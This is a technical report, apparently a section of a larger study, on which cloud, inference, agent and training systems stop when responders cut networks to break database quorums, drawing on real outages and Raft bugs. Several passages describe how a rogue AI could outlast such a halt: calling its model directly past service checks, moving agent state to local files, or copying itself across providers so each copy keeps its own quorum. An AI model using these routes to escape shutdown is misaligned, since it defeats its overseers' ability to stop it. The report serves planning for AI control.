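*Cassandra* (Xie, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a research protocol that combines the two approaches. The protocol, which is unrelated to the Apache database of the same name, is designed for groups in which some replicas may send false messages. To tolerate f such replicas, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members. A final decision needs votes from all but f of them, which Xie and colleagues call a strong quorum. Ordinary protocols of this kind halt when no connected set of replicas has a strong quorum.

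Cassandra also uses a weak quorum of f + 1 votes, which guarantees that at least one honest replica holds the proposed commands. When no strong quorum is available, a round goes as follows:

1. Every replica broadcasts a proposal, so the group does not depend on a leader.
2. Each replica ranks the proposals it has received. It prefers the one that builds on the most recent strong-quorum decision, then the one with the most recent weak-quorum decision. A shared random number breaks ties.
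3. Each replica votes for the proposal it ranked first.
4. If a proposal has at least f + 1 votes when the time limit expires, the replicas accept it provisionally, and later proposals can build on it.

In Cassandra, a proposal becomes final only after it and its immediate successor have both won strong quorums. Suppose four replicas, one of which may be dishonest, split into two pairs. An ordinary protocol needs three votes, so it halts. Cassandra lets each pair extend its own provisional chain, because this takes only f + 1 votes, where f is the number of replicas that may be dishonest. After the network heals, the replicas agree on one chain, and client commands that were only on the other chain have to go through the process again. No final proposal changes, so the protocol does not contradict the CAP theorem.

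Xie and colleagues tested a prototype with 31 replicas in Northern Virginia, São Paulo, Frankfurt and Singapore, in groups of eight, eight, eight and seven. With f = 10, a strong quorum is 21 votes and a weak one is 11. They isolated 11 replicas, including one entire region, which left 20, one short of a strong quorum. The other protocols committed nothing, while Cassandra kept executing commands provisionally. In a similar test within Northern Virginia, its provisional throughput fell by 15%.

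To stop the provisional work as well, responders have to leave every connected group with fewer than f + 1 votes. Separating all four regions in the test would do this, because none has more than eight replicas. If two regions stayed connected, they would have at least 15 replicas and could continue the provisional work.

The prototype can return provisional results to clients. A payment program that waits for a final decision would halt during the partition, but a program that acts on provisional results would keep running and might send a message or start a job based on a result that the replicas later discard.

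### Running models and agents

Quorum loss does not interrupt AI inference, the computation a model performs to answer a request, because inference uses parameters already in the processors' memory and writes nothing to a replicated database. A large model may be spread over several servers, but these are normally close together in one data centre, so a cut between regions does not separate them.

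The commercial service around the model is easier to stop. It may check the customer's key, count usage against a limit and save the conversation. If any of these steps waits for a write to a halted store, customers get errors within seconds, even though the model could still answer. But a rogue AI that controls its own servers could send requests directly to the model and skip those steps.

If such a model regularly fetches data with temporary credentials, it might stop within hours, when they expire and cannot be replaced, as happened to some Redshift clusters. Otherwise it could run until its program crashed or its hardware failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates a deliberately harsh failure rate of one interruption per chip per year. Even at that rate, a model on eight chips would run for an average of more than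 six weeks before the first interruption.

An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools to act on the model's answers. Developers often make an agent save each step in a database so that it can resume after a crash. If the database has lost its quorum, an agent that waits for confirmation of each save stops at the next one, probably within seconds or minutes. An agent that gets its work from a halted queue stops after its current task.

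An agent that keeps its notes in memory or in a file on its own machine is unaffected. An agent that can write and run code might switch from the database to a local file. Halting the database is therefore a fairly reliable way to stop agents that follow their original design, but it works poorly against one that is trying to continue.

### Training across regions

In conventional large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data in parallel. After each step, they average their proposed changes to the parameters, and no copy starts the next step until the average is ready. Every copy must take part, which is a stricter requirement than a majority. A network cut that separates some copies from the rest therefore stops them all at the end of the current step, usually within seconds.

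A cut between regions does not stop a training run whose chips are all in one region. The run might fail later if it saves its progress in another region, but its operators could save it locally instead. If a run's chips are spread across regions, some newer systems can drop the chips they can no longer reach, reconfigure, and continue with the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues assume this reconfiguration takes tens of seconds. The side with the software that controls the job could then resume training.

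Companies have begun to spread single training runs across buildings and regions, which makes frequent averaging difficult. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train alone for H steps before the learners combine their results. In the original version, the learners wait for one another before combining. If H is 100 and each step takes three seconds, an isolated learner stops within five minutes.

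Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 418* that a successor called DiLoCoX was used to train a model with 107 billion parameters over one-gigabit-per-second connections, about the speed of a fast home Internet connection. The learners keep training while they exchange results, but DiLoCoX still synchronises them, so a complete cut would presumably stop training after a round or two.

Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes the waiting. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compare its design to a choice under the CAP theorem. Conventional training requires consistency, so every chip must use the same parameters, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo lets the learners' parameters differ so that training can continue through hardware failures and network problems.

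Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe a system in which learners send pieces of their models to a central program, the syncer, which combines them and sends back updated pieces. Before each update, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, K. They call K a quorum, but it is 1 in most of their experiments. The system doesn't have to prevent two sides of a partition from making different decisions, because the syncer can merge the results later.

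If responders isolate one of eight learners, the syncer continues with the other seven. The isolated learner also continues, because in the published algorithm it never waits for the syncer or for other learners. It stops only when the count of shared steps it receives from the syncer reaches a target, so it would run indefinitely. It would train a separate copy of the model with an eighth of the chips.

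If responders isolate the syncer, the shared model stops improving while all eight learners train separately. In practice, the learners might stop for other reasons. Google's version uses a system called Pathways to allocate chips and direct their work, and a learner that lost contact with its part of Pathways might receive no work.

The experiments support the claim about the seven learners better than the claim about the isolated one, because they removed learners from service instead of leaving them running behind a partition. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training continued after entire learners were lost, and that those learners later rejoined. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight learners used 88% of their capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for a single job that drops failed chips.

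Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of two to five gigabits per second. According to Douillard, training across eight data centres needs about 0.84 gigabits per second with this method and 198 with conventional training. If responders closed 99% of a 200-gigabit connection, the remaining two gigabits would be too little for conventional training to be practical but more than enough for Decoupled DiLoCo.

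### Disconnected clouds and independent copies

Some cloud equipment outside a provider's main regions still depends on them. AWS sells Outposts, which are racks of its servers in customers' buildings, and runs Local Zones, which are small sites near large cities. According to AWS's *Zonal services*, both do their ordinary work locally, but their control planes are in a parent region. If responders cut the connection to that region, programs already running can continue, but customers cannot start new virtual machines.

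Other clouds do not have this weakness. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own control planes, identity system and billing, and AWS designed it to keep operating without a connection to the rest of the world. Google sells a version of Distributed Cloud for sites that never connect to Google or to the Internet. Customers of such a cloud can still start, move and scale programs after a network cut outside it. Responders could halt its services only by separating the voting replicas inside it, which would require its operators' help.

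A rogue AI could use ordinary cloud services to avoid depending on a shared quorum. Suppose it has copied itself to three providers, and each copy has its own database with all its voting replicas in one region. If responders cut every link between the providers, each database still has a full quorum. The copies can no longer coordinate, but each can continue with whatever is in its own region, so responders have to stop them one by one.

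### Effects by layer

The table applies when the store each layer depends on has lost its majority everywhere. For training, it applies when the groups of chips are cut off from each other.

| Layer | Effect | What stops it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Running virtual machines | Continue | A crash, disk trouble or loss of power; AWS's ran unaffected through the 14-hour outage |
| Starting or changing virtual machines | Stops | The first write that fails, or the expiry of leases within hours |
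| Sign-in and temporary credentials | Degrade | Failed lookups at once; expiry of existing credentials, often within hours |
| Running Kubernetes containers | Continue | Failure or restart of their node |
| Starting, moving or scaling containers | Stops | The loss of etcd's quorum, within seconds |
| Databases that need a majority | Writes stop | The cut itself; clients may wait seconds for an error |
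| Dynamo-style stores, local quorums and mergeable types | Continue on each side | Shutting down the servers or cutting off their clients |
| The Cassandra consensus protocol | Provisional work continues | Leaving every connected group with fewer than f + 1 votes |
| Model inference | Continues, though the service around it may fail | Expired credentials within hours, or a hardware failure after weeks or longer |
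| Agents that save each step in a database | Stop | The next save, within seconds or minutes |
| Agents that keep their state locally | Continue | Loss of the model, a necessary tool or the machine |
| Tightly synchronised training | Stops, but one side may resume | The end of the current step, usually within seconds |
| Original DiLoCo and DiLoCoX | Stop | The next synchronisation, often within minutes |
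| Decoupled DiLoCo | Continues, with separate models on isolated learners | Stopping each learner, or its loss of contact with Pathways |
| Disconnected clouds and independent copies | Continue in full | Separate action inside each one |

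## What stopped in three real losses of data centres

Much of the table above is based on how products are meant to behave, which can be checked against three outages. Google's Paris region lost a quorum in April 2023 after a fire, AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates lost two of its three zones to drone strikes in March 2026, and Google's London region lost power in one zone in October 2026. In all three, the machines in the affected buildings went off, whereas a network cut would have left them running, so the most relevant evidence is what stopped in the buildings that still had power.

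### Paris: one building with two votes

In each region, Google keeps its control-plane records in an internal version of Spanner. The region's identity service, which checks what each user and program may do, depends on the same database. The Paris region has three buildings with separate power, cooling and networking, and each should have held one of the database's three replicas. According to Google Cloud (2023), a misconfiguration had put two of them in the same building. A write needs votes from two replicas, so the loss of that building stopped the database.

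On 25 April 2023, water from a cooling pipe leaked into a battery room there and started a fire. These were the main events, in US Pacific time, which is nine hours behind Paris:

- **19:42.** Google finished switching off the cluster of servers threatened by the leak. This removed 58% of the virtual machines in one zone, but the region as a whole kept working.
- **23:04.** On the fire marshal's order, engineers began shutting down the entire building, and the regional database lost its quorum.
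- **03:38, 26 April.** Engineers removed Paris from Google's list of available regions, which repaired the management console for customers elsewhere.
- **12:47.** The database had a quorum again.
- **14:42.** The identity service reopened, after Google had refreshed its out-of-date permissions.
- **15:14 to 18:40.** Storage, messaging and data-analysis services recovered one after another.
- **19:00.** The control plane for virtual machines worked in every zone, and the machines outside the water-damaged cluster were back.

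The database had no quorum for 13 hours and 43 minutes. Elsewhere, Google dates the regional failure to 23:29, when the building was completely off, so the loss of quorum may have been up to 25 minutes shorter. The control plane for virtual machines took another six hours to recover fully.

The two replicas were in different clusters within the building, but Google does not specify which ones. If one was in the cluster that Google switched off first, the database ran on its two remaining votes for more than three hours without any regional failure, then stopped when it lost one more, which is how a group of three should behave.

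In the other two buildings, the identity service and the control planes of many services stopped. Some of Google's regional disks also became read-only. Each regional disk keeps a copy of its data in each of two zones and has a lease in the regional database. No disk had both copies in the closed building, but 79% had one there. With the database down, these disks could not establish which copy was allowed to continue, so they stopped accepting writes as a precaution.

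The 79% of regional disks that stopped had lost a copy as well as the database that held their leases, so the figure does not measure the effect of a lost quorum alone. The other 21% had both copies in buildings with power, and Google describes no such failure for them. A disk whose two copies can still reach each other may therefore keep accepting writes for some time after the lease database halts.

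Google reported that the outage affected the region's virtual machines and disks as well as the systems that manage them. It did not say how many were affected outside the zone with the leak, and it did not distinguish machines that had stopped from those running with a read-only disk. Its updates during the outage also described an emergency shutdown of multiple zones, so some machines may have stopped because they lost power. Still, Google's outage is less reassuring than AWS's in October 2025, when virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. A planner cannot assume that running machines are independent of a regional database when their disks hold leases in it.

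### Failures outside Paris

Some console pages collect information from every region before they display anything, so they failed when the Paris region did not respond. For about four and a half hours, customers around the world could not open the pages for creating virtual machines and disks, and Google advised them to use its command-line tool.

Some customers with machines in Paris could not create machines in other regions either. They used a naming system that checks for duplicate names in every zone where the customer has resources, and the Paris zones could not respond. Customers with Paris data in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could not list their datasets across all regions until 10:00.

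The halting rule does not predict these failures, because the functions that failed need a response from every region, not just a majority. They recovered long before the quorum did, because engineers only had to stop the software from querying Paris. Engineers later added Paris back to the list of regions to query through two gradual configuration changes, which lasted until 19:00. Responders who halt one region should expect some failures in others, and expect the provider to repair those within hours without lifting the halt.

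### London: one zone lost, quorum probably kept

At about 07:00 local time on 20 October 2026, one of the London region's three zones lost power. An underground cable had failed, and the backup generators did not start because their controller detected voltage on a second supply line that engineers had disconnected for repairs. The batteries ran out within minutes. The outage disrupted UK banks (Euronews, *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks*, 2026). Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but most customers' services did not recover until about 13:00, largely because storage devices needed lengthy checks after losing power abruptly.

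Did the regional Spanner database keep its quorum? Google Cloud's *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) does not settle the question. Google lists Cloud Spanner, the product it sells to customers, among the affected services, without giving details. The indirect evidence suggests that the internal database kept its quorum:

- The identity service, which could not work without regional Spanner in Paris, is not on the list of affected services.
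- Google found no effects outside the London region.
- In a version of the report dated 27 October, Google described the regional control planes as degraded but not fully out of service.
- After the Paris fire, Google had begun checking the placement of these replicas in every region. With one replica in each zone, London would have had two votes left.

The London outage therefore shows, by comparison, how much a region can lose when a site fails but the main quorum survives. Workloads moving out of the failed zone filled the spare capacity in the other two zones, and some management functions stalled while waiting for responses from the failed zone. AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to begin some automatic failovers. BigQuery jobs were slow or failed for about five hours.

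Some regional disks also failed to switch to their surviving copy, which Google attributed to the unusual order in which parts of the zone failed. After the Paris fire, Google said the affected disks would have kept working if Spanner had stayed up. The London failures suggest that at least some of them might have stopped anyway.

Three effects appeared in Paris but not in London: a general stop of the regional control planes, the loss of the identity service, and console failures in other regions. They are the best available estimate of what losing a regional quorum adds to an outage at Google. The estimate is rough because Google had more than three years between the two events to improve its systems, and one of its stated aims was to keep the console working when a region could not respond.

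### Apigee X: a closer comparison

A second system in London, Apigee X, provides better evidence. This Google product handles requests to companies' software interfaces, such as those from a shop's mobile app to its ordering system. Its datastore has three replicas, which should be in three separate zones, but a scheduling misconfiguration had put two of them in the zone that lost power, the same mistake as in Paris.

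According to Google Cloud, the datastore lost its quorum and Apigee X returned errors in the region for 7 hours and 19 minutes. The errors were concentrated in a few clusters. Presumably the other clusters' replicas were placed so that two votes remained, which was enough to continue. All the clusters ran the same product and went through the same power failure, so replica placement is the most likely reason for the difference.

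Customers' requests to Apigee X also failed because the software that handled them needed the datastore, whereas the clearest losses in Paris were in control planes. A lost quorum can stop only management or the service itself, depending on how often the service uses the store.

The errors lasted almost six hours longer than the power failure in the data halls. Engineers had to restore the affected replicas in nearby zones. Recovery from a deliberate halt would probably take less time, because a network cut would leave the missing replicas running and they could rejoin when the links returned.

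### The Emirates: lost votes or lost capacity?

AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates also has three zones. On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, local time, a strike started a fire in one of them, and the fire department cut the power, including the generators. AWS first said only that "objects" had hit the building. The Stack reported that AWS later confirmed drones had directly hit two of its sites in the country.

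For about 17 hours, the region had two working zones. S3, AWS's storage service, kept working normally, according to *Increased Error Rates* (2026), AWS's log of updates on the outage. The next morning a second zone lost power. S3 and DynamoDB then returned many errors, and customers could not launch new virtual machines anywhere in the region. AWS's management console and command-line tools also failed for many customers.

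This pattern looks like the loss of a quorum, since a group of three replicas keeps working after losing one and stops after losing two. But AWS never mentioned a quorum in its public updates, and losing two-thirds of a region's buildings also removes computing capacity and copies of data. The table separates the possible causes.

| What AWS reported after the second failure | Evidence for a lost quorum | Evidence for lost machines or data |
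|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB errors | Strong: a write to an ordinary table has to reach two of three zones | AWS also had to repair damaged tables |
| S3 errors when saving files | Moderate: saving improved after software changes, while both zones were still damaged | The surviving zone may have lacked capacity |
| S3 errors when reading older files | Weak | Strong: full recovery depended on repairing the damaged sites |
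| No new virtual machines | Moderate: EC2's management software relied on DynamoDB in the October 2025 outage | Strong: AWS said that it also needed enough capacity before it could allow normal launches |

The DynamoDB inference is the safest, because AWS engineers have described the two-of-three rule. For S3, webhosting.today notes that AWS keeps data in at least three zones by default, but this does not show how many zones must confirm a write.

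About 27 hours after the second failure, AWS reported that saving and listing files in S3 was improving. A few hours later, customers could read newly saved files, but requests for older ones still often failed. AWS had been deploying updates to let S3 work with its remaining equipment. It did not describe the updates, but they may have reduced the number of zones that S3 needed for a new write. If so, AWS engineers worked around the halt in little more than a day, and responders who wanted S3 to stay halted would have needed their cooperation.

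The cause of the launch failures is harder to identify. After the first strike, AWS had already warned that demand in the two remaining zones was making some types of machine scarce. It later allowed a limited number of launches, but made further increases depend on available capacity as well as the recovery of S3 and DynamoDB. Nobody outside AWS can determine from this how many launches a lost quorum alone would have blocked.

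Some management functions failed even before the second strike. For example, requests to list network interfaces were expected to fail unless the customer specified which ones to look up. As with Google's console after the Paris fire, a function that tries to collect answers from every site can fail when one is missing, regardless of how many votes remain.

AWS said that virtual machines already running in the third zone "should not be affected". This was an expectation, but later updates broadly supported it. On 3 March, AWS described that zone as operating normally, apart from services that depended on the damaged zones. By the end of April, the region had gone two months without two of its three zones. AWS told customers then that the region could not reliably support their applications, although some workloads still functioned normally.

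AWS's Bahrain region failed in a similar sequence, but more slowly. It lost one zone in March, and AWS restored management of virtual machines in the others within hours. The region became unavailable after damage to a second zone in April. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that in September AWS told customers it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in the first damaged zone in the Emirates. Quorum loss does not explain that permanent loss, because replicas that are merely cut off from one another keep their data.

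### How a network cut would differ

In Paris, London and the Emirates, these databases each had all their voting replicas in one region, so only a network partition between buildings in that region could have stopped them.

In Paris, replicas were misplaced so that one building held two votes, and shutting it down halted the database. If responders had instead isolated that building and left its power on, its two replicas could have continued to form a quorum and accept writes. The table compares the intended placement with the actual one.

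| Votes by building | First building loses power | First building is isolated but stays on | All three buildings are separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1, as intended | Writes continue in the other two | Writes continue in the other two | Writes stop |
| 2-1-0, as in Paris | Writes stop | Writes continue in the first building | Writes continue in the first building |

A planner who treats an outage caused by a power failure as a rehearsal for cutting network links can therefore be misled. In Paris, cutting the first building's links would have left the database running there, although the fire makes that building look like the weak point. To stop the database, responders would also have had to separate the two replicas inside the building.

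If responders had disconnected all three buildings from each other, and no building had held a majority of the database's votes, more regional disks might have become read-only than in the fire. Each regional disk had its two copies in different buildings, so the cut would have separated every pair and halted the database that held the disks' leases. Disks that store all their data in one zone might have been unaffected.

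A network failure gives some idea of what happens inside an isolated site. On 9 December 2020, a faulty change to permissions prevented the software that controls the network in one London zone from choosing a leader. The zone's network ran normally for several minutes without a leader, then lost its connection to the rest of Google's network. The machines stayed on during the disconnection, which Google Cloud (2020) reported lasted 1 hour and 24 minutes.

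About 60% of the zone's virtual machines became unreachable from outside, but communication within the zone mostly worked, and shared file storage remained largely usable from inside it. Customers could not create or delete machines in the zone. These results fit the prediction that isolated programs keep running while their management stops.

The disks fit it less well. Reads and writes got stuck on 59% of the standard disks in the zone, even though the equipment had power. Google did not explain why. A program that kept its data in memory could have continued, but one that needed an affected disk might have hung. More of an isolated site's work may therefore stop than its power and local network connections would suggest, though a planner cannot count on this without knowing the cause.

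Outside the zone, about 79% of Google's high-availability SQL databases in the region were down for less than five minutes because they failed over automatically. Most of the region still had a working network, so the isolation caused services to move. None of the four outages combined a network cut with the loss of a regional quorum, so the effects of both together can only be inferred from the separate cases.

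Leaving the machines on helps recovery, because there are no buildings to repair and no disks to check after a sudden loss of power. But the 2020 reconnection still caused problems. While the zone was isolated, Google's software had moved some customers' private network tunnels to other zones. When the zone returned, the old gateways for those tunnels were still running, and their out-of-date state triggered several software bugs. The bugs kept 4.5% of one type of tunnel in the region down for another 8 hours and 10 minutes, almost six times as long as the cut itself.

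## Software faults, partial cuts and dishonest replicas

The halting rule assumes that the software follows its protocol, that the cut leaves no stray connections, and that every replica is honest. If one of these assumptions fails, the halt may fail too, with part of the network still writing when it should have stopped. Often the halt still works, but replicas that should hold identical data no longer do. Responders facing a rogue AI might accept damaged data, but they need to know whether they are risking that or a failed halt.

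### Failures reported up to 2018

In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, including MongoDB, Elasticsearch and ZooKeeper. They took 88 from developers' public bug trackers, going back to 2011, and 16 from reports by the database-testing project Jepsen. They found the other 32 by injecting network faults into seven systems.

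About 80% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. 90% gave the client no warning, and 21% left damage that outlasted the partition. These are shares of known failures, not of all network cuts. Alquraan and colleagues left out low-priority bugs and any failure that a crashed server could cause, which probably raises the share of serious ones.

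The study provides little information about the network cuts usually needed for a full halt. A single partition was enough to cause 99% of the failures it examined, but a service with replicas split 1-1-1 or 2-2-1 across regions halts only when the network breaks into three pieces.

Most of the failures put the data at risk rather than the halt. Leader election was the mechanism most often at fault, usually because an old leader and a new one overlapped. In MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB, an isolated leader could not update the data but still answered reads. Conference slides by Alquraan and colleagues show that VoltDB's isolated leader also applied a write to its own copy first, then answered reads with the new value until it shut down. Programs on the minority side could therefore act on a write that the service had never committed.

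Apache Ignite, which keeps data in memory across several servers, failed to halt when partitioned. Its servers assumed that any server they could not reach had crashed, and removed it from the group. After a complete partition, the servers on each side removed those on the other and kept running. In one test, Alquraan and colleagues created a lock that only one program was supposed to hold at a time, and a program on each side acquired it. More cuts would presumably have produced more independent groups, each still working. The study lists Ignite as strongly consistent, so a planner can't take that label as proof that a product will halt.

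All of this applies to versions from 2018 or earlier. Almost half of the failures required developers to redesign part of the system. MongoDB, for example, got a new election protocol. The individual bugs are in the past, but their range is a good reason to test a product before relying on it.

### Two leaders in one term

Ongaro and Ousterhout's proof covers their specification of Raft, not the programs that implement it. In July 2026, Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, which sells software testing, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

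Antithesis ran three servers in a simulated environment with random faults while a client sent them random commands. Each server kept a running hash of the commands it had applied, so servers that had applied the same commands in the same order would have the same hash. In one log, the three servers agreed up to command 243, but then one applied a different command 244 from the other two. Partitions and an unreliable network were enough to cause this, without any crash or disk fault.

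Antithesis has a commercial interest in such results, but the evidence for HashiCorp Raft, which Consul and Vault use, is good because the article gives logs and traces each bug to its cause in the code. The article had not yet given the same detail for the others.

The worst HashiCorp bug comes from a shortcut. A server handles most messages one at a time, in its main thread. A separate thread handles heartbeats as soon as they arrive, presumably to prevent needless elections. But a heartbeat can carry a newer term, so two threads may change the server's term at the same moment. Suppose A, B and C form a cluster and C is in term 280:

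1. A heartbeat from term 285 reaches C, together with B's request for a vote in term 286.
2. The heartbeat thread sees that 285 is higher than 280 and prepares to update the term.
3. Before it does, the main thread moves C to term 286 and votes for B.
4. The heartbeat thread finishes its work and sets C's term back to 285.
5. A asks for a vote in term 286. C has lost track of having voted in that term, so it votes for A as well.

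A and B now each have two votes, including their own, so both lead term 286. Antithesis logged a real case in which two servers won the same term about three milliseconds apart, each with the third server's vote.

A complete cut between A and B cannot produce this result by itself, because both candidates have to reach C. The bug also doesn't let a group of servers without a quorum elect a leader, because C's second vote goes to a different candidate and each candidate still needs votes from two different servers. If responders isolate all three servers, none can win an election or commit a write.

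The data are at risk just before the cut and after it ends. According to Lim's article, the race can occur when a server has just recovered from a fault and is catching up on queued messages, which is roughly what happens when a halt ends. It could also occur shortly before the cut. Suppose A and B both win term 286, and responders then isolate A. B commits a payment as entry 41 with C's help, while A writes a different entry 41 that it cannot commit. When responders restore the links, the two entries have the same position and term. Raft's check treats such entries as identical, so A could keep its own version and later apply it without an error message.

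The same shortcut can corrupt the log in another way, though this requires even more contact between the sides. Suppose A and B cannot reach each other, but both can reach C. A wins term 7 through a delayed vote from C after B has already won term 8. B's heartbeat then reaches A while A is preparing a new entry, and A labels the entry with term 8. Some servers may accept A's entry and others B's, and both versions can be committed. This cannot happen if the link stays cut, so responders should avoid intermittent cuts, such as those caused by a routing change that some devices apply before others.

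The two other HashiCorp bugs that Antithesis reported can keep a service down after the network heals. If a leader loses its quorum while handing leadership to another server, a marker in its memory may never clear. That server can win a later election and then refuse every write until someone restarts it. The second bug traps a follower in a loop where it receives a full copy of the data, rejects the next log entry because of old entries it should have deleted, and receives the full copy again. The cluster then has one fewer working replica than its operators think.

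Raft's formal specification models each server as doing one thing at a time and omits snapshots and leadership transfers. The bugs appeared where HashiCorp's code went beyond that specification. In 2018, Alquraan and colleagues similarly blamed failures in proven protocols on optimisations.

### One broken link among three servers

In a partial partition, two groups of servers cannot reach each other, but both can reach a third group. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, a study of 51 such failures in 12 systems, stresses that the cluster is still connected, so the theory for complete partitions does not apply. Partial partitions accounted for 29% of the failures in Alquraan and colleagues' study.

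Partial partitions occur only when the network does not reroute traffic around the blocked path. DynamoDB's traffic, for example, goes through the third region when one link breaks. But a faulty switch or a firewall rule may block one pair of servers without triggering rerouting. Responders could accidentally create a partial partition by missing one path, or by blocking traffic between two regions and forgetting a third.

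Suppose A leads a three-server Raft cluster in term 7, and only the link between A and B breaks. A can still commit writes with C. B receives no heartbeats, so it moves to term 8 and requests C's vote. C moves to term 8 too, and votes for B if B's log is up to date. The next time A contacts C, C replies with term 8 and A steps down. If B won C's vote, it now leads, but A doesn't receive B's heartbeats, so A moves to term 9 and the sequence repeats. Each election interrupts writes.

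The cycle ends if C starts an election and wins. C can reach both of the others, so neither starts another election to replace it, and the service runs normally through C. A single broken link may therefore cause anything from a brief pause to a long series of interruptions, depending partly on random timers.

In an older version of MongoDB, C could not resolve the conflict by becoming leader if it was an arbiter, or witness. Alquraan and colleagues describe A and B repeatedly deposing each other until the network healed. In Elasticsearch, the server connected to both sides could follow two leaders at once. Both leaders accepted writes, and one leader's writes disappeared after the network was repaired.

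RethinkDB, a database based on Raft, had a more complicated failure in a group of five replicas, A to E. A and B could not reach D and E, but C could reach all four. An administrator asked D to reduce the group to two replicas, so D removed A, B and C. C then deleted its log, including the record of its removal, and when A and B next contacted it, it answered as a member of the old group. This gave A, B and C a majority of the old group, while D and E had a majority of the new one. Both groups accepted writes, so the data diverged and neither group halted.

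In Raft, voters reply directly to the candidate, and followers reply directly to the leader. After a partial cut, a planner therefore has to find the server with the most direct connections and count the votes it can reach, including its own.

| Remaining connections | Most votes one server can reach | Votes needed | Can any server reach a quorum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers in a line | 3 | 2 | Yes, the middle one and both ends |
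| Five servers, all connected only to A | 5 | 3 | Yes, A |
| Five servers in a line | 3 | 3 | Yes, the middle three |
| Seven servers in a ring | 3 | 4 | No |
| Five servers split into AB, CD and E | 2 | 3 | No |

The ring of seven should stop, even though there is a path between any two servers. This halt is fragile because the service could resume if the network or the software began to forward messages around the ring. *Tight Bounds on Channel Reliability* (2025) refers to a proof that consensus is possible when working channels connect the members of an available quorum in both directions, even if some of the connections are indirect. The halting rule is safer because it treats all seven as one connected group and requires responders to separate them.

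Some links fail in only one direction. In one case that Alquraan and colleagues cite, a primary server's heartbeats reached its backup but everything sent to the primary was lost, so the backup did not take over and the system hung. One-way failures made up 2% of their sample and mainly affect software that sends messages without first setting up a two-way connection, so they are too unreliable to use for a planned halt.

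### Cloudflare's outage of November 2020

*A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, explains how a six-minute partial failure of a network switch in one of Cloudflare's data centres disrupted the company's customer dashboard and API for six and a half hours on 2 November 2020.

Each rack of servers had two switches, and either could carry the full load if the other failed completely. But one switch failed only partially. It dropped some traffic while still appearing healthy to the connected servers, so they kept using it.

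One server in that rack, node 1, belonged to a three-member etcd cluster. Its traffic to node 3, the leader, went through the bad switch, while its traffic to node 2 went through the good one. Node 1 repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. None of the elections produced a leader that node 1 could reach, and each one blocked writes. The cluster was read-only until the switch recovered, even though nodes 2 and 3 formed a majority and could communicate normally.

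The rest of the sequence, in UTC, was:

- **14:43.** The switch began to misbehave.
- **14:44.** etcd errors started.
- **14:45.** Two database clusters could no longer report through etcd that their primaries were healthy. The software that managed them promoted a replica in each, without losing data.
- **About 14:49.** The switch recovered without human intervention.
- **21:20.** The first replica of the worse-affected database was ready, and performance returned to normal.

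The promotions did the lasting damage, because a defect in the management software made each one force a rebuild of all the other replicas. One cluster recovered quickly, but the other, which handled logins and checked API requests, had more reads than its primary could handle alone. Engineers reduced the load by slowing other work, such as sending emails and distributing security certificates. They also manually redirected some reads to replicas in a second data centre, which helped the API but made the dashboard worse for a time, because login sessions could not move between the two sites. At the worst points, a quarter of API requests failed and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual. Cloudflare's worldwide network, which delivers customers' websites, was unaffected.

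At Cloudflare, as at GitHub two years earlier, a brief network fault triggered a failover whose effects lasted for hours. Patroni by default makes a database read-only when its coordination store halts, but Cloudflare's management software promoted new primaries, and the databases kept writing. Halting a coordination store may therefore trigger activity in the systems that depend on it.

### PreVote, CheckQuorum and Omni-Paxos

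The outage drew attention to the fact that Raft's specification guarantees less than its reputation suggests. Petrenko, an engineer who works on the database Tarantool, points out that a cluster can follow the specification and still be unable to accept writes, even when most of its servers are running and connected. Developers have several remedies that make partial cuts less likely to stop a service.

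With PreVote, a server holds a trial election before it moves to a new term. Other servers support the candidate only if they would vote for it in a real election and have not heard from a leader recently. In Cloudflare's cluster, node 2 was still hearing from the leader, node 3, so it would have refused node 1. Node 1 would have stayed in its old term, and nodes 2 and 3 could have continued writing.

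But PreVote can keep a leader in place after it has lost the ability to commit anything. Suppose E has crashed and the leader, D, can reach only B, while A, B and C can reach one another. D cannot commit anything with two of five votes. A and C hold trial elections, but B rejects them because it still receives D's heartbeats, so each candidate gets only two of the three votes it needs. CheckQuorum solves this by making a leader step down when it has not heard from a majority within a set time, after which A, B and C can elect a new one. MongoDB's ten-second limit for an isolated primary has the same effect.

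Even with both remedies, Raft can fail to elect a leader when the best-connected server has an old log. Suppose a cluster has five servers, A to E, and the latest committed entry is on B, C and D. C then loses all its connections, and B, D and E can reach only A. Only A can reach enough servers to seek the three votes it needs, but it lacks the entry, so B and D reject its vote requests. The cluster has no leader until more links return.

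Omni-Paxos, which Harald Ng, Paris Carbone and Seif Haridi developed at KTH in Stockholm, avoids this by separating the election from the log. Its servers regularly exchange messages showing whether each can reach a majority, and they vote only for a candidate that can. The winner does not need the most complete log, because it can collect missing entries afterwards. In the example, A would win and fetch the entry from B or D. The OmniPaxos project advertises it as more resilient to partial connectivity than Raft.

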